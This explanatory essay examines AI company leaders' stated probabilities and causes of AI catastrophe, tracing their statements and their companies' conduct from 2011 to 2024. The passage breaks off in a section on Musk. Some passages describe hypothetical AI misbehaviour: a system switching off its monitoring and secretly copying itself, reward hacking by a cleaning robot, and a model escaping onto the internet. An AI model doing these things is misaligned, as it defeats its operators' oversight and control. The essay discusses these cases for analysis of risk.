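# What AI company leaders say would cause an AI catastrophe, and whether their companies act accordingly

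## What a stated probability covers and how to read the causes behind it

Several people who run leading AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have given a probability. Their estimates range from "non-zero" to 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Beyond this group, the range is far wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

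People usually call such an estimate p(doom), meaning the speaker's personal probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It remained jargon among people who worried about AI until 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led newspapers to cover their concerns.

The cause a leader gives for an AI catastrophe is more useful for judging what the leader's company does than the stated probability, which gets most of the attention. AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended, people might use AI as a weapon, or rivalry might leave too little time for safety work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) remarked that Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% and yet "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". The range suits Amodei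 and Musk better than Altman, whom other lists put only at "above zero". The contrast is puzzling, but two leaders who both say 20% have reason to act differently if one fears terrorists using a chatbot and the other fears the chatbot itself.

### The leaders and their companies

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Google, responsibility is more divided. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, and Legg is its Chief AGI Scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do all the thinking a human can. Legg also edits the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that opened in September 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind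 Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he had become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist on 5 August 2026. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. This affects any comparison of Hassabis's words with Google's conduct, because he was partly responsible for whether to hold back a model released in 2024, while responsibility for a model from November 2026 rests much more with Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. The August date isn't a sharp dividing line, though. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalising a shift that had already begun, and Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while".

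Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI, the maker of the Grok models, early in 2026. The AI business became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence", after President Trump asked for that term (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company was using the new name by 22 October (SpaceXSI, 2026, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*). Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also develop advanced models, and their leaders make a useful comparison.

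### What a bare percentage leaves open

There is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each estimate as a personal judgement about several things, including how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to align and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios.

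Some critics go further and reject putting a probability on AI catastrophe at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, records the view that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Altman also objected to such estimates in the autumn of 2026. The critics are right that the estimates can't be precise, since no evidence could distinguish a 12% risk from a 17% one. But they seem wrong to dismiss the numbers altogether. People put odds on wars and elections that have no exact precedent, and a listener who hears "about 20%" at least learns that the speaker does not think the danger is remote.

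A more practical difficulty is that two speakers with the same number can mean different things by it. There are four gaps to fill.

A stated probability depends on which outcome it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three: human extinction, in which everybody dies; irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its own future for good, possibly while living in comfort. The choice of outcome can more than double the estimate. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave about 20% for AI takeover and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Reporting often blurs the difference. Axios' explainer gives Amodei's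 10% to 25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presents the same range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". In September 2025, Amodei himself gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

The figures that Axios lists for Musk and Amodei don't specify a time period. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year. Over a decade it is about 1% a year, and a company deciding about its next model would have to take it far more seriously. Some surveys do specify a period. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

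Stated probabilities of catastrophe rest on different assumptions. Some assume that very powerful AI arrives, and others include the chance that it doesn't. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, reached about 20% in 2023 from several inputs, among them a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. If catastrophe requires human-level AI by then, his estimate becomes 40% assuming it arrives. Estimates also differ in whether they count on people to respond. Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. On that view, the risk before people respond is quite different from the risk after, and speakers don't always make clear which they mean. Finally, some estimates reflect only the speaker's own judgement, while others take account of what other people think.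 In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10% to 20% after considering other people's views.

Readers nearly always have to find the attribution, meaning the cause or causes a speaker gives for the catastrophe, in what the speaker says besides the probability. Another of Bengio's inputs, for example, was a better-than-even likelihood that "AI or humans themselves" would turn the technology against humanity at scale. That figure combines the risk from a rogue system with the risk from people such as terrorists. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four components for their economic model and knew of no expert who had estimated them.

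Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining estimates that differ in endpoint, time horizon or conditions. This rules out averaging the leaders' numbers and casts doubt on ranking the leaders from most to least worried.

### The causes, and why a race is usually not one of them

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, suppose a company trains a system to run experiments and rewards it for results. The system gets results faster when nobody interrupts it, so it learns to switch off its monitoring and copy itself to computers its operators don't know about. It can do this without hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system with almost any task, but they add that this doesn't mean every capable AI will seek power.

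Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as a small group with little training in biology that gets a chatbot to guide it through making a pathogen. The system may be working exactly as its developers designed it. A model that follows instructions perfectly may even be more useful to attackers, so preventing misalignment would not by itself prevent misuse.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment could cause it, and so could recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. For example, a company might find a dangerous flaw in its newest system only after its engineers have stopped understanding how the system works and hospitals and banks have come to depend on it. The phrase "loss of control" therefore doesn't identify a single cause. Constantin reports that in September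 2026 the directors of the DeepMind Institute named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and, for later, "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". The present concerns are largely about misuse, while the later one could result from misalignment or from people no longer understanding the systems.

Concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain control that others cannot check. A government whose soldiers and officials are AI systems could ignore an election without needing people to cooperate. This could happen because the systems were perfectly aligned with that government's wishes and would carry out its orders.

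Competitive dynamics are the pressure from rival companies or countries to develop and release AI faster than safety work allows. Leaders mention this pressure constantly, but unlike the other causes they list, it leads to harm only through another cause. Suppose a company plans three months of testing, hears that a rival will release a model next week, and tests for ten days instead. The shorter test does harm only if the model has a problem that longer testing could have found, such as a hidden goal or a willingness to help with weapons.

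In this case, the hidden goal is the direct cause of the catastrophe, and the race is an aggravating condition that makes it more likely. Most of the danger from the race would go away if companies solved alignment and blocked misuse, even if they kept racing. Stopping the race without solving alignment would reduce the danger by giving researchers more time, but wouldn't eliminate it.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment as a pathway of its own, and a leader can reasonably call competition a direct cause of catastrophe if they have certain scenarios in mind. A state that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first might start a war to prevent it. Or companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that keep people in charge fall behind, until no person has a real say. That handover could happen even if no single system were misaligned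 and no user were malicious. Usually, though, a leader who cites "the race" is explaining why the risk is so high without saying what would do the damage.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show what this does to a percentage. Suppose a speaker believes in three independent risks: 12% from misalignment, 8% from misuse and 7% from everything else. The world avoids catastrophe only if it escapes all three, so the total is

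1 − (0.88 × 0.92 × 0.93) = 0.247, or 24.7%.

Suppose also that competition causes half of the misalignment risk. Without competition, the misalignment risk falls from 12% to 6% and the total risk becomes 1 − (0.94 × 0.92 × 0.93), or 19.6%. The effect of removing each of the other factors can be calculated the same way.

| Factor removed (invented figures) | Total risk left | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
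| None | 24.7% | – |
| Misalignment | 14.4% | 10.3 |
| Misuse | 18.2% | 6.5 |
| Everything else | 19.0% | 5.7 |
| Competition | 19.6% | 5.1 |

The savings add up to 27.6 points, more than the whole risk. The direct causes overlap. In some possible futures, misuse and misalignment would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe, so removing only one of them saves nothing there. This overlap lowers the combined savings from the three direct causes to 22.5 points. Competition raises the sum again because its 5.1 points are also included in the 10.3 for misalignment.

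So neither a speaker with these beliefs nor anyone else could divide the 24.7% among four causes. We can only measure the race's contribution by estimating how much lower the total would be without it, and that estimate is sensitive to how much of each risk we attribute to competition. If competition were responsible for half of all three risks, removing it would lower the total by 11.8 points to 12.9%, a larger reduction than removing any direct cause. Two leaders could agree on every number here and still name different causes, because one is thinking about the mechanism and the other about what would help most.

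Real risks would not be independent, because a country that is careless about one is probably careless about the rest. This dependence changes the figures, but the causes still can't be separated.

### What each cause would lead one to expect

If the causes work differently, companies should act differently depending on which ones they believe in. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that misalignment, misuse and competitive deployment may call for different safeguards. They do not turn this into a test of companies, and no standard test exists. The pairings in the table are inferences from how each cause works.

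| Cause the leader names | Conduct one would expect | Conduct that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Alignment research; willingness to hold back training | Training stronger systems on schedule while known problems remain |
| Misuse | Safeguards against dangerous requests; restricted access; protection of model weights | Wide release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards |
| Competition | Coordination with rivals; support for binding rules; costly delays taken alone | Lobbying against rules that would bind every competitor |

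Of the causes in the table, misalignment requires the most from a company. A misaligned system can do harm inside the company that trains it before any customer uses it, so delaying the release is not enough. Misuse requires access to the model, so a leader who fears only misuse can keep training stronger models without contradicting themselves, provided that the company controls who uses them and protects the weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone who holds it run the model. Loss of control requires much the same precautions as misalignment, plus limits on how much AI research the AI does unsupervised. A leader who worries about concentration of power should accept outside checks on their own company.

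Competition is the hardest cause to judge, because believing that the race is dangerous can justify going faster. A leader may also think that a less careful rival would win if the careful company stopped. Governments reason the same way. Axios reports that Vice President Vance, asked whether the United States could step in to stop a dangerous AI, wondered whether China would pause if America did. A company's failure to delay on its own is therefore only weak evidence that its leader doesn't mean what they say about the race. A delay that significantly sets the company back is much stronger evidence that they do. Public calls for everybody to slow down fall somewhere in between, since they require little of the caller until somebody acts on them. Support for binding rules is stronger evidence when the rules would hurt the speaker's own company, and weaker when a large company could comply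 easily and a small one could not.

The same action can also be consistent with fear of several causes of catastrophe, or have nothing to do with any of them. A company might hold back a model because it fears misuse, doubts the model's alignment, or lacks the computers to run it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June 2026 target when Hassabis changed jobs, and Nolan lists the delay among the company's troubles, along with the departure of senior researchers. Google had not chosen the delay, and Pichai told staff that day that "we have to accelerate all this work".

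## 2011 to 2022: the founders' first explanations

Before they had products, the founders had less to gain if the public thought AI was powerful and dangerous, so their early statements are some of the better evidence of what they feared. They did still have investors and researchers to win over. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the technology writer Brian Merchant writes that OpenAI had no business model before it released DALL-E and ChatGPT, and that its leaders pointed partners and investors to the pursuit of AGI instead.

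### Legg's estimates in 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers to ask how dangerous they thought AI was. He posted their answers on LessWrong, where they are indexed as *Interview series on risks from AI*. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, replied that the chance of human-level machine intelligence was 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster interrupted progress.

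Kruel also asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he distinguished this from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He put the chance of that at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg's range is narrower in scope than most figures for p(doom). It covers only badly built AI, over a period of about a year once human-level AI has arrived. If Legg had also thought that developers were as likely to build AI well as badly, and that well-built AI carried no such risk, his overall range would have been 2.5% to 25%. Kruel didn't ask him how likely developers were to build it badly.

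Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He expected a team of engineers who understood a human-level system to scale it well beyond human ability, after which it would probably start to improve itself. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast or could prove impossible. He said little about why such a machine would turn on people, only that if it decided to get rid of us it would do so efficiently, which is why he thought prolonged suffering unlikely. His explanation therefore implies that the direct cause of a catastrophe would be a machine with its own goals, and that self-improvement would give it the power to act on them.

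He also told Kruel that too few people were aware of the danger, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem in making AI provably safe before building it, because nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work. That is a reason to do some of the building first, as DeepMind was doing.

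### Altman's posts and Musk's warnings

In 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. That year he published *Technology predictions*, a blog post listing famous forecasts that had turned out wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's claim that X-rays were a hoax. The last entry was the view that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous, which he credited to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015.

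Altman had set out his view in two posts called *Machine intelligence*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. A machine pursuing almost any goal, he argued, might wipe us out for the resources we use, with as little malice as we feel towards bacteria when we wash our hands. Developers usually give a program something to optimise, and Altman had learned as a student that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. He was describing misalignment, about as plainly as any company leader has since.

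In another 2015 post, *The Software Revolution*, he worried that a few hundred people in an office with laptops might be able to build an AI that could end human life. Building an atomic bomb, by contrast, takes a nation's resources because enriching uranium takes so much energy. He proposed sensible safeguards and an effort to keep well-meaning people ahead, perhaps with a good AI that could stop a bad one. He underestimated the hardware required. By 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was asking for thousands of specialised processors, and leading models now need enormous data centres, which a government can find much more easily than an office.

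Altman wanted the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI, to guard against both deliberate misuse and accidents. A new agency would look for groups training such systems, and companies would periodically show it what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get a person's approval for each round of a system's self-improvement and submit parts of their code to outside reviewers. The first superhuman system would have to do no harm, detect others under development and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules, and asked for public money for safety research. He argued that a little regulation would not hand the lead to another country, because American companies were too far ahead. He thanked several people for reading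 drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

Musk's public warnings were more dramatic and vaguer about how AI would cause a catastrophe. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". In July 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it did serious harm, saying that afterwards would be too late. That September he wrote that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

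### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman, and the court case and OpenAI's blog posts made public years of emails that show what he and Altman privately thought about the purchase. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

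On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because spreading power among many people seemed safest. Yet five people would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. He also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

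Musk's fear of Google was partly personal. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that he testified about asking Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Musk recalled Page answering that this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is one side's memory of a private conversation, given in a lawsuit, but Musk's worry about Google also appears in emails from the time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

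By September 2017 Musk's colleagues had the same worry about him. The founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it at first, though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk broke off the talks that day and left the board in February 2018.

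Concentration of power seems to have been a real concern for OpenAI's founders, alongside the misalignment that Altman had put first in public. It seems to have shaped both why they founded OpenAI and how they fell out. A sceptic could say that Altman raised it because he wanted Musk's money, but that can't explain the 2017 letter, in which Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main funder.

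### "It will be built anyway"

In his email of May 2015, Altman made an argument that founders of several AI companies have used since. The argument is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one person does, and the result depends on who gets there first and how careful they are. Careful people should therefore build it, because if they don't, people who worry less will.

The argument needs two further premises, and they are easier to doubt. Careful people have to stay careful while they compete, and their arrival must not hurry everybody else by enough to cancel the benefit. Some made-up numbers show how sensitive the conclusion is to the latter. Say the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the existing leader builds the first AGI and 10% if a more careful newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its entry lowers the risk to

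(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 16.7%.

If the extra competition makes both companies cut their testing, so that each becomes a quarter more dangerous, the risk is 20.8%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. The newcomer reduces the risk only if each company becomes less than one-fifth more dangerous. Nobody has measured the actual increase, so well-informed people can disagree about whether founding a laboratory did good.

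OpenAI's entry raised the pace, at least in hiring. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman told him that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to the new staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year to be in the business of building safe AGI. *Speedrun* (2025), a podcast episode about this period, treats it as a paradox that Musk, Altman and Amodei warned loudly about AI and became "the very people racing to develop it". Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, founded a second AI company, xAI, in 2023.

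Brockman told *Wired*'s fact checker in 2016 that many AI agents with similar abilities could keep any one bad actor in check, though he didn't claim to have all the answers. Musk likewise told the journalist Steven Levy that he wanted AI to be widespread. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) pointed out that having many owners protects people from a tyrant but not from an accident that any owner can cause. In its story, anybody can cheaply build an atomic bomb that usually blows up half the world if the builder makes a mistake. The authorities send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

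A correspondent sent Musk that essay in January 2016, and Sutskever largely accepted its argument. He agreed that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and if AI could improve very suddenly, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everybody should share the benefits, and publishing the science in the meantime was useful for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Keeping the science private makes an accident less likely, but it brings back the original worry, because the public then has to trust whoever controls the company.

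Amodei later answered the race objection by saying that a careful competitor can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. OpenAI's most concrete answer was a promise to stop competing.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). Brockman had outlined the thinking behind it that January, when he told Musk that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. In the Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about late-stage AGI development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

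OpenAI left most of the terms to be settled in case-by-case agreements. It didn't say who would judge a rival's values, whose forecast would count, or whether assistance meant lending staff or handing over computers and models. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and experts could disagree for years about whether a project was two years from meeting that definition. No outsider could enforce the promise.

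The clause also applies only when another developer is ahead and is careful. OpenAI could keep going at full speed if it was in the lead, or if the leader was reckless, which is when a race is most dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because helping a reckless rival would be worse than competing with it. But it means the clause does little to limit competition in general, and elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI committed to staying at the "cutting edge of AI capabilities". Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

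OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse, and released it later that year. Altman now calls the worry misplaced. OpenAI still delayed the release for the reason it stated, though it gave up little by waiting because it wasn't yet selling a model.

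That March OpenAI also set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. A draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk listed dangers of AGI, including machines with badly specified goals, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grew out of control without improving anybody's life.

### Accidents, and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei's early account of the danger was more technical and deliberately modest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrates five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

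In two of the problems, the designer rewards the wrong thing. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. One rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision, which is reward hacking. In a third, the designer knows what they want but can't check often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight. The last two come from how the robot learns. It may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or it may use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory.

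The obvious fixes cause other problems. A designer who can't list everything the robot shouldn't disturb might penalise it for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't safe for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy.

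Altman had described much the same problem a year earlier, but his version involved superintelligence and extinction. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and that the same problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous. They listed misuse as a separate topic. Their account called for experiments on existing systems and did not require anyone to stop building AI.

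Amodei joined OpenAI that year and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. Their explanations have changed over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), both said they wanted a whole organisation to pursue a "focused research bet" on scaling and safety together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said more bluntly that OpenAI's leaders had not been taking seriously how unpredictable the models were or how people and states might use them. By then Anthropic was one of OpenAI's main competitors, and the harsher account served its interests. Money may have mattered too. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a 2021 *Financial Times* report that the split followed disagreements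 over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Amodei said in 2022 that existential risk was "part of the motivation". He said that if people built systems more capable than themselves, with different aims, the systems might do "something really scary that we can't stop". He was much more cautious than Altman had been in 2015, calling this an argument with many steps that seemed at least potentially legitimate.

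The Amodeis also gave a new reason for building large models: safety problems change with size. Dario Amodei said that a model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70% to 80% right. Yet the models' general ability to predict text had improved smoothly. Dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly, and researchers who had only small models would miss them. He compared large models to a company's computers, which are neutral in themselves and become safe or dangerous depending on what people do with them. The comparison answers concerns about alignment better than concerns about the race, because a more capable model can push rivals to hurry no matter what research its makers do on it.

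Anthropic did act on that worry once. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had real commercial costs. If he was right, it is the strongest evidence from these years that a founder accepted commercial losses for his stated beliefs, though it rests on his own account. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back.

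## 2023 and 2024: the first percentages and the first regulatory requests

ChatGPT made its developers famous, and in 2023 reporters and senators began asking them how AI might go wrong. The executives named more causes than they had when they founded their companies, and their answers often depended on how far ahead they were looking.

### Altman and "lights out for all of us"

In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), recorded that January, an audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine, and the worst was "lights out for all of us". Newspapers quoted the worst case for years but paid less attention to his next remark, that he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case" in the short term.

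The phrase is odd, because misuse usually means deliberate harm. Altman began describing someone getting a very powerful system, then broke off to say that it wasn't as if "the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He probably meant people causing a disaster they hadn't foreseen with a tool they didn't understand, which falls somewhere between misuse and misalignment. He added that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they intended when they imagined what AGI would be like. But Altman himself had argued in 2015 that a machine might wipe us out without malice, so the argument he was dismissing never depended on an AI deciding to be evil.

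One LessWrong commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* agreed that misuse would cause more of the harm in the short term, but thought that the short term "could be quite short". The commenter also pointed out that misuse and misalignment can be hard to separate. If thieves stole a model from OpenAI and ran it recklessly, OpenAI might call this misuse, even if the theft was catastrophic because the model was misaligned.

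Altman also told StrictlyVC that nobody could overstate the importance of alignment work, but that it was almost the same thing as making AI more capable. He said deep learning would solve both, and that progress on one had so far helped the other. A company that believes this can fear misalignment and still see no reason to slow down, which matters for judging OpenAI's conduct. The LessWrong commenter accepted that some safety research makes models more useful, but rejected the conclusion. The commenter argued that a smarter system understands better that people don't want it to kill them, but that the less capable systems before it couldn't have killed anybody. On this view, safety matters once a system can do serious damage, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help.

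OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after more than six months of safety work on the trained system. In July it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. One would expect this from people worried about misalignment, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

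### What Altman told the Senate

*Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) lists several causes that Altman added in the months after the StrictlyVC interview. He wrote in a February blog post that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, could do "grievous harm to the world". He told ABC News that he worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and other developers who would leave out OpenAI's safety limits. He also told Lex Fridman that economic shocks could happen without superintelligence.

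On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence and the continued existence of humanity, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman then replied that his worst fear was the industry doing significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. He was more specific about the next election, saying that models that could manipulate people through "one-on-one interactive disinformation" were a significant area of concern.

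The danger he described most concretely to the Senate was a form of misuse that would not end humanity, but the regulation he requested went much further. He wanted a new agency to license any AI work above a certain level of capability and to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Independent auditors would check the companies. One dangerous ability he suggested testing for was a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet, which is a problem of control. He thought the ability to help create new biological agents would also be a good threshold for requiring a licence.

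Critics saw a market leader asking for rules that would keep competitors out. Altman had a partial answer, because he told the senators that he didn't want to burden small companies or open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold. His company's lobbying is harder to reconcile with his testimony. *Time* reported that June that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk, a category with much stricter duties. Someone could consistently support strict rules for future systems and think that GPT-3 didn't need them. Still, the European law was already being written when OpenAI sought lighter treatment under it, and nobody had drafted the stricter rules that Altman requested.

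By May 2024 his concern had shifted further from sudden disaster. He told an audience in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024) that subtle dangers concerned him more because people were more likely to overlook them. His example was that society might not adapt quickly enough.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. The signatories blamed an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They saw loss of control as the danger and competition as making it worse, and a pause would address both.

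Musk signed the letter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Altman said that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If that was true, a pause might have changed little for OpenAI at first, although agreeing to one would have set a precedent. No leading laboratory announced a pause, though Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026.

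Two months later, on 30 May, all three signed a much shorter statement, 22 words long, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei supported the statement, which called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg signed too. Shin lists Musk as a signatory, but his name wasn't on the statement when it was published.

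The signatories named no cause, and their comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war don't suggest one. A pandemic can begin with an accident or without any human mistake, while somebody has to launch the missiles in a nuclear war. Leaving out the cause helped the organisers reach agreement, because a biologist worried about engineered viruses and a computer scientist worried about machines with their own goals could both sign without deciding who was right. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of possible measures would have diluted the message.

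In June, Hendrycks and two colleagues published an overview of catastrophic risks that covered four causes, namely malicious use, competition, accidents inside organisations and rogue AI. In its chapter *AI Race* they argued that companies and countries feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive, which serves each of them in the short run but leaves everybody worse off. Saying so in the May statement would have meant criticising the companies whose leaders they wanted to sign it. Whether or not this influenced the drafting, the signatures show that the three executives publicly treated extinction as a serious risk, but not what any of them thought would cause it, how likely it was or what their companies should do.

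### Musk's percentages and his theory of truthful AI

In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that there was about a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity, though he thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. Axios uses only the 20% figure.

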